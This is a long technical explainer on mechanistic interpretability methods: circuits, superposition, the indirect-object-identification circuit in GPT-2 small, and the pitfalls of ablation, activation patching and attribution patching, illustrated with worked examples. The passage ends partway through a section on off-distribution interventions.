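# Features and circuits in neural networks: what ablation and patching can and cannot show

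## Networks as graphs of parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Engineers choose the operations and their order, but an automatic training procedure adjusts the millions or billions of constants in them, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what a given weight is for, so the people who build a network don't automatically know how it works.

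Researchers try to explain a neural network by splitting it into parts, proposing a job for each, and testing the proposals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe these three steps as reverse engineering. To test a proposal, researchers remove a part's contribution (ablation) or overwrite its activity with activity from a different input (activation patching), then observe the effect on the output. A failed test may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the researchers split the network into the wrong parts.

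### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers usually describe them as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

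The stream passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, made of several attention heads working side by side, and then an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron). Every head and every MLP block reads the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

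One last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at what comes next. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each block reads the stream.)

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a vector called the query at the position where it writes, and a vector called the key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the key's position. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, according to these weights and writes the result into the stream. Which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them depend on different matrices, so researchers can study them separately.

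An MLP block processes each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at that position, the W's and b's are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that σ outputs are the neurons, and a block typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. This isn't true of a single coordinate of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does.

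### Drawing the graph

Each part reads the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier parts have written to the stream. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with an arrow from each part to every later part that might use its output. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block. That makes 156 parts if each head and each MLP block counts as one. With the embedding at the start and the logits at the end, the graph has about 11,600 arrows, or about 32,500 if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately.

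Researchers can choose the size of the nodes, because the mathematics does not fix it. A node can be a whole layer, a head or MLP block (below, "component" means only these coarse parts), a head at one particular position in the text, or a single neuron. An activation is the number that a neuron produces, or the vector that a head produces, on a given input. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that any of these architectural units is the natural one, because neurons and heads often do several unrelated things and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

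The main alternative is to use features as nodes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector points in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The idea in this form goes back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles in *Zoom In*. An exact definition has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes anything a network might find that humans have no concept for. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a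 neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition, that a feature's activation must both predict the concept and affect the behaviour connected with it. A direction that only predicts the concept does not count as a feature under this definition.

A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of a network's nodes and of the arrows between them, that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Olah and colleagues built their circuits from features and the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used coarser nodes, attention heads. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore differ simply because one has coarser nodes than the other.

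### Why neurons are awkward units

Neurons are not ideal nodes for the graph because many of them stand for more than one thing. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property common to all three. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

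The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes others appear weakly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two of them are seldom active together and the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this. They trained a network to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features were common, a network with five features and two numbers to store them in kept only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored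 all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

A smaller example, which can be worked by hand, stores three features, A, B and C, in two numbers by giving each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. No bias is added, so b = 0.

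| Features present | Stored pair | Read back as A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. When two appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. If each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each appears on half of inputs, more than half of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, which makes the scheme useless.

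Because of superposition, ablating one stored number in the same example damages two features and deletes neither. Setting the second number to zero leaves feature A intact, but B alone and C alone now give the same readout, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C, so nothing downstream can distinguish them. Researchers dispute whether superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic without it.

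### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one task in one small model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John, who appears twice, is the subject (S). They generated the prompts from 15 templates, each used with the two names in either order, and drew the names from a list of 100 first names.

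Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This count is lenient because it ignores every word except the two names; the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports 79.7% success. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because a model whose first guess is "the" can pass the two-name comparison but fail a stricter test.

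Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a short algorithm: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Proposed job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
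| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the record at "went" to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", fetch that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
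| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when researchers have removed the name movers |

Some of the evidence for the name movers doesn't depend on intervening on a running model. Wang and colleagues took the model's early representation of a name, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head copies, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the name was usually among the five lowest logits instead. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads hedge, so that the model is less confident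 when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared ("avoid that position") rather than the name itself ("avoid John"), a detail missing from the three-step algorithm. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts in which one signal or the other was wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T. P is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it points to the other name. T is 1 when the name signal is right, −1 when it gives the other name, and 0 when it gives an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

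### Three claims about a decomposition

An account like this one makes claims of different strengths. The weakest is that changing these parts changes the behaviour. Even this depends on which other parts are running. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all after they knocked out every MLP block after the first. Knocking out the later blocks one at a time would not have shown that the model needs them as a group.

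Another claim is that these parts suffice, so that the network would still do the task if only they were working normally. Neither claim implies the other. If a network holds two copies of the same mechanism and either can do the job, each copy suffices, but the network can still do the task when only one is removed. The parts claimed to suffice also include whatever the researchers left switched on. The 26 heads come close to the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP blocks in that comparison, so their result is for the 26 heads and all twelve MLP blocks together. Barez and colleagues also point out that finding one pathway that carries a behaviour does not show how many others carry it.

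The most ambitious claim specifies which parts perform a computation, what they compute and how. Here, the claim is that the network drops the repeated name because it is repeated, and that the duplicate token heads detect the repetition. Behaviour on the ordinary prompts cannot settle this, because in every one of them the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause. A model that tracked grammar and ignored repetition would give the same answers.

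Wang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with prompts that mention both names twice. They added a sentence about Mary ("Mary had a good day") after the opening, in which John and Mary go to the store, and before the clause in which John hands over the milk. A grammatical rule would still give "Mary". The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Performance did not suffer when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the drop. This is good evidence that repetition affects the model's choice. It also counts against the three-step algorithm as a full description, because that algorithm would drop both names and have nothing left to output, whereas the model still chose "Mary" about three times in four. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these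 prompts. They also leave open what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend and what the MLP blocks contribute.

Ablating or patching a part mainly tests whether it matters, and running a circuit with everything else ablated tests whether the circuit suffices. To support a claim about how the parts compute, an experiment must show that the network's internal states vary as the steps of the proposed algorithm would, including on inputs where a rival algorithm would behave differently.

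## Ablation and patching: what removing or restoring a part shows

Tests of whether a part matters compare two runs of the network, an ordinary run and one in which a researcher overwrites that part's activation. Write f for the network, x for the prompt, S for the part (or set of parts) and M for the metric, a single number computed from the output, such as the logit difference. The effect of S is then

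Δ(S) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

The parts before S run as usual, and the parts after it recompute their outputs from the altered stream, so Δ(S) includes all downstream effects. Ablation replaces the activation of S with an uninformative value: zero, an average, or the activation from a random other input. Activation patching replaces it with the activation of S on another, chosen prompt. The formula doesn't specify which value to insert, which prompt to start from or which metric to use, and each choice can change Δ(S).

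### One prompt pair, step by step

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each activation in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other. On every run, M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small's logit difference on such prompts averages about 3.5, so this example uses an M of 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one.

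1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record M, here −3.5.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the S-inhibition heads, discard their outputs and insert the saved clean ones. Let the later layers run on from there.
4. Record M again and express the change as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

(M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

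A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the S-inhibition heads this way and got 1.04. With the numbers above, M would rise to about 3.8, and the model would score "Mary" higher than "John" as the next word after "Mary gave a drink to". This fits the job that Wang and colleagues proposed for these heads, because the signal from the clean run turns the name movers away from "John" even though the corrupted sentence repeats "Mary".

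A share of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a patch can produce it without restoring anything. If a patch removed all the model's information about the names, both names would get the same logit, M would be 0, and the share would be 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that general damage can look like recovery on this metric, and they advise checking each answer's logit separately.

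### Necessity and sufficiency

The procedure above is denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a part suffices to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs that part. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, which a network with only two parts can illustrate.

Suppose A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output Y is either "A AND B" or "A OR B".

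| Experiment | State of the parts | Y = A AND B | Y = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 (finds A) | 1 (misses A) |
| Noise B | A = 1, B = 0 | 0 (finds B) | 1 (misses B) |
| Denoise A | A = 1, B = 0 | 0 (misses A) | 1 (finds A) |
| Denoise B | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 (misses B) | 1 (finds B) |

Noising identifies both parts of the AND and neither part of the OR, and denoising does the reverse. Noising A leaves the network in the same state as denoising B, but the results differ because noising compares that state with the clean run, whereas denoising compares it with the corrupted run.

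Noising and denoising agree when the parts' effects add. If Y = A + B, noising A lowers the output by 1 and denoising A raises it by 1, whatever B's value. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats AND, OR and this "ADDER" as the three gates from which one can build any circuit. It points out that most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on noising and therefore cannot fully recover OR gates.

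Trained networks contain OR-like structures, such as the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit. Knocking out only the name movers understates what they do, because the backups then copy the name instead. In such cases, the effect of removing several parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is called an interaction effect.

Calling a part "sufficient" because denoising it restores the behaviour also overstates the result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. Denoising one part at a time identifies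 only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because the word in the position of "Peace" is still random. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. For the same reason, denoising the whole final residual stream would restore any behaviour in any model without showing how the model produced it.

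### Nodes and paths

All of these experiments patch nodes. When a researcher changes a head's output, every later part that reads from the residual stream receives the changed version. Path patching sends the changed version to only one later part. Because each part's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can replace part A's clean output with its corrupted output in part B's input, while every other part still receives A's clean output.

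Path patching can distinguish arrangements that look identical under node patching. Suppose patching A changes the output C, and so does patching B. A may act on C only through B, or it may act on C directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second case.

In the Nobel example, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer, because the head then computes its clean output by itself. In noising, three connections must stay clean for a clean run to keep working when all the others are corrupted: these two and the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes, and that the full circuit may extend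 well beyond it.

### What to put in the part's place

Researchers who don't want to build prompt pairs can ablate instead, but they still have to choose a replacement value, and with each option they test a different counterfactual.

| Replacement | What goes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the part wrote nothing? |
| Mean | The part's average activation over a set of prompts | What if the part wrote the same average on every prompt? |
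| Resample | Its activation on a random other prompt | What if its output belonged to the wrong prompt? |
| Gaussian noise | Activations computed after adding large random numbers to the embeddings of key words | What if those words were garbled? |
| Chosen prompt (patching) | Its activation on a paired prompt | What if this one detail were different? |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage on the task | How well could the rest of the network do without any information from this part? |

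The names are not standard. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, also call noising with a paired prompt "resample ablation".

Zero has no special meaning inside most networks. A neuron that stays near 2.5 on every input carries no information about the input, but later layers may still depend on a value near 2.5. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that comes from a different prompt or conflicts with the outputs of other parts.

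Their remedy is to replace the part with whichever constant keeps the network's predictions closest to its original ones, averaged over the task. They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because a random replacement chosen independently of the prompt does, on average, the average damage of its possible values, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information as the best constant, so any additional damage they do must be spoofing.

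On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most of the damage measured by the usual ablation methods turned out to come from spoofing. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block and recorded how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as inserting the mean. The choice of method also changed how the components ranked. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from replacing activations with those from a paired prompt, compared with 0.59 for zeroing.

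However, the constant used in optimal ablation depends on the set of task prompts, and the part may never produce that value on a real input. The method also assigns no importance to a part that only supplies a constant on these prompts, because the search can find the same constant.

Gaussian noise raises further problems. Researchers have used it mostly to locate where a model recalls facts. They add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore clean activations a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, this method had produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a comparable one ("The Colosseum") instead of adding noise, the peak was hardly visible, and across their settings the peaks with noise were two to five times as high. Li and Janson compared noise with an optimal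 constant in the same model and found that noise made the effect of attention layers look less concentrated. Restoring the best group of five layers at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant but only 20.2% with noise, while groups in the middle of the network recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise can therefore make an effect look more or less concentrated in particular layers, and no simple correction will undo this.

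Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes off-distribution activations, internal states that no ordinary input produces. They found some support for this in IOI. When they corrupted the repeated name with noise, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when they swapped the name instead.

### A group of neurons that matters without carrying the answer

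A small experiment shows that two replacement values can give completely different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The metric was the answer margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. For each question he picked 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin.

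Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to rephrased questions. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model answer.

Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 0%, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Inserting the average over other questions had no effect either. This is because the activations hardly varied between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing, by contrast, removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, but nothing suggests that this signal has anything to do with Paris.

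Both results can be right. The model needs these neurons to be on, but their exact values on a given question don't seem to matter. Without the second test, a researcher could easily have described them as neurons that store or retrieve capitals.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and this part of it covers one small model, 20 questions and interventions at the last token only. It also doesn't establish what the constant signal is for, because all the replacement values came from questions about capitals in the same two-option format. The neurons could still be signalling that the question is multiple-choice or that it is about geography.

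### What the two prompts share

Patching cannot detect a part that has the same activation on both prompts. Replacing one activation with the other changes nothing, so Δ(S) is exactly zero however much the model relies on the part. Heimersheim and Nanda's example pairs "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that register that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because both prompts have those properties.

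The choice of prompt pair therefore determines what to look for. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of IOI corruptions to the clean sentence used above, in which the names appear in the order "Mary, John … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs, so patching can find it | What stays the same, so patching misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | Which name is repeated, and where it first appeared | That a name is repeated at all |
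| John, Mary … Mary | Which name is repeated | Where it first appeared (second in both) |
| Mary, John … Anna | Whether a name is repeated | Which two names appear at the start |
| Anna, Tom … Paul | All the names, and the repetition | Grammar, and the fact that a name should come next |

The step-by-step example uses the pair in the top row. This pair is useful for finding the parts that switch the model from one name to the other, but a part that only signalled "some name occurs twice" would score zero.

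Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice between reasonable prompt pairs can matter. They patched every attention head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they swapped the second mention of the subject, as above, and used the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers, which are among the best-supported parts of the IOI circuit. When they instead changed the names in the opening clause, they detected all three with almost all of their methods.

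"Necessary" and "sufficient" are relative to the prompts being compared. When denoising shows that the S-inhibition heads are sufficient, they are sufficient to switch the model's answer from one name to the other in a sentence where the corrupted run has already set up everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt pairs for exploring, because they isolate one property at a time. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to handle.

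### How the metric changes the verdict

Suppose that a head always adds 2 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Its apparent importance depends on the metric and on where the model was before the head acted. (The probabilities below count only the two names.)

| Logit difference | Change in logit difference | Probability of the right name | Right name ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
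| −5 to −3 | +2 | 1% to 5% | No, then no |
| −1 to 1 | +2 | 27% to 73% | No, then yes |
| 3 to 5 | +2 | 95% to 99% | Yes, then yes |

The head does the same thing in every row. Measured by probability, it looks ten times as important in the middle row as in the others. Measured by accuracy, it gets full credit in the middle row and none in the others. If many heads each contribute a little, measuring by accuracy may credit the whole effect to whichever head happens to change the model's answer from wrong to right.

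The logit difference avoids this because, apart from layer normalisation, each part's output adds to it or subtracts from it. Parts that raise both names' logits equally, such as a head that promotes names in general, don't change it. The metric is therefore useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it can miss parts that cause the model to produce a name at all.

Probability is especially weak at detecting parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. In Zhang and Nanda's denoising runs, the corrupted model gave the original answer an average probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below their detection threshold. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no floor. When they changed all three names, the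 probability of the original answer fell to 0.05%, and they detected neither head using probability.

The metric can also change where a process seems to happen. In the factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared MLP effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The claim that the model looks up facts at the subject's last token would therefore seem well founded if they had used only probability, but doubtful if they had used only logit difference.

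Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved. It can detect changes that a comparison of two names misses, but also many that are unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but suggest computing several metrics, since running the model takes far more compute than scoring its output.

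### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every part and every prompt, which becomes expensive when the parts are a model's tens of thousands of connections. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which M changes as each activation changes slightly, and assumes that this rate holds all the way to the replacement value:

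Δ(S) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇M

Here a is the activation of S on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation of S on the clean run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every part at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input.

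The estimate is exact if M is a linear function of the activation, but it can be badly wrong when M levels off. Suppose M = a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, with a = 3 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0, and a part that accounts for the entire behaviour appears to do nothing. Using the gradient at a = 0 instead gives 3 × 1 = 3, which is three times the true effect.

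Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 3) give an estimate of 0.6, and a hundred points give 0.99. Their method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), blends the two prompts' token embeddings in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. They found five blends enough in practice. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. The clean run's output has a KL divergence of zero from itself, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is zero and plain EAP would score every connection zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes flat regions as a known failure mode of EAP, which EAP-IG can mitigate.

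For six tasks, Hanna and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance each method's highest-scoring connections could reproduce. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all of them. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's selection was useless until it contained 1,000 connections. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which this task needs. On IOI, however, neither EAP nor EAP-IG matched real patching when the metric was the logit difference. Connections chosen by real patching quickly recovered more than 80% of performance, while those chosen by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

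More recent work tries to predict when the estimate will be wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a Taylor remainder. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

true change in M = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, ∇M · δ. Zhang and Wang also compute the second-order term, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and divide its size by the size of the first-order term. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is safe to use, while a ratio near 1 suggests that even its sign may be wrong.

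They also found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the patched neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. Adding the network-wide term in five small steps along the path reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The small steps matter when M levels off. In the example above, the second derivative at a = 3 is also zero, so a single correction there would change nothing.

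An approach that needs less computation is to run some of the real patches and learn from the estimates' errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) includes a demonstration on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the error. Errors on a single prompt also tend to be in the same direction, and the same components tend to have errors across prompts, so a few exact measurements can correct many unchecked estimates. On a factual completion task, these corrections reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

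All of these methods estimate the results of patching, so they also depend on the prompt pair, the replacement value and the metric. They score parts one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of separate effects do not guarantee that a circuit assembled from them will reproduce the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is patched at once.

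## Interventions that create states the network never enters

Adding noise to a prompt's embeddings is an obvious way to put a network into a strange state, but swapping one real activation for another can do it too. This is the basis of a general objection to ablation and patching:

1. An intervention can produce an off-distribution activation.
2. The network may respond to this activation through pathways that ordinary inputs leave idle.
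3. The effect of an intervention therefore need not show how the behaviour normally arises.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that interventions usually mislead, only that a successful one may not reveal the ordinary mechanism.

### How ordinary values combine into a strange state

Suppose part of a network produces two numbers, and on every ordinary input the pair lies inside a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. One input gives (0.9, 0) and another gives (0, 0.9). If a researcher runs the network on the second input but patches in the first number from the run on the first input, the result is (0.9, 0.9). Each number is within its usual range, but the point lies outside the disc, about 1.27 from the centre. If both original points are random draws from the disc, about 9% of such patches land outside it.

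*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost every shape a set of activations can have, swapping coordinates between members can produce a point outside the set. Suppose that swaps never lead outside the set. Choose, for each coordinate, any value it takes somewhere in the set. Patching these values in one at a time produces a point that has all of them, so the set must contain every combination of individually possible values. Among convex sets (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. A trained network's activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because neurons tend to vary together. However, the theorem guarantees only that some patches leave the set, not how many do or how far they go.

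Similarly, patching a whole head inserts an activation that the network does produce, but normally alongside different activations elsewhere. For instance, denoising the S-inhibition heads in the IOI example makes their signal inconsistent with the sentence about which name is repeated.

Grant and colleagues tested three methods for divergence in practice, using language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which directions to patch. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between intervened and natural activations, which is the smallest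 average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. It was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this shows only that the methods cause divergence, not that conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

### When divergence matters

Divergence does no harm if nothing downstream depends on it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a deviation v in the null space of W, meaning that Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and the rest of the network computes what it would have computed without the deviation. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything downstream, so that a deviation is "behaviourally null" if adding it never changes the output. For example, later layers might use only the sign of a number that is about 1 on short prompts and about 5 on long ones. Patching the 1 into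 a long prompt creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Whether a deviation is harmless also depends on the claim. If a layer's weight matrix W maps the deviation v to zero (Wv = 0), the coordinates' contributions still add up to the same total, but each one may have changed. A claim about the whole layer would still hold, but a claim about one weight might not.

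To illustrate harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues built a network in which a state of four numbers feeds three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the sum of its neurons' activations is above zero, and B otherwise. Two ordinary states produce each output. The intervention subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state.

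| State | h | n₁, n₂, n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B1 after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B2 after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

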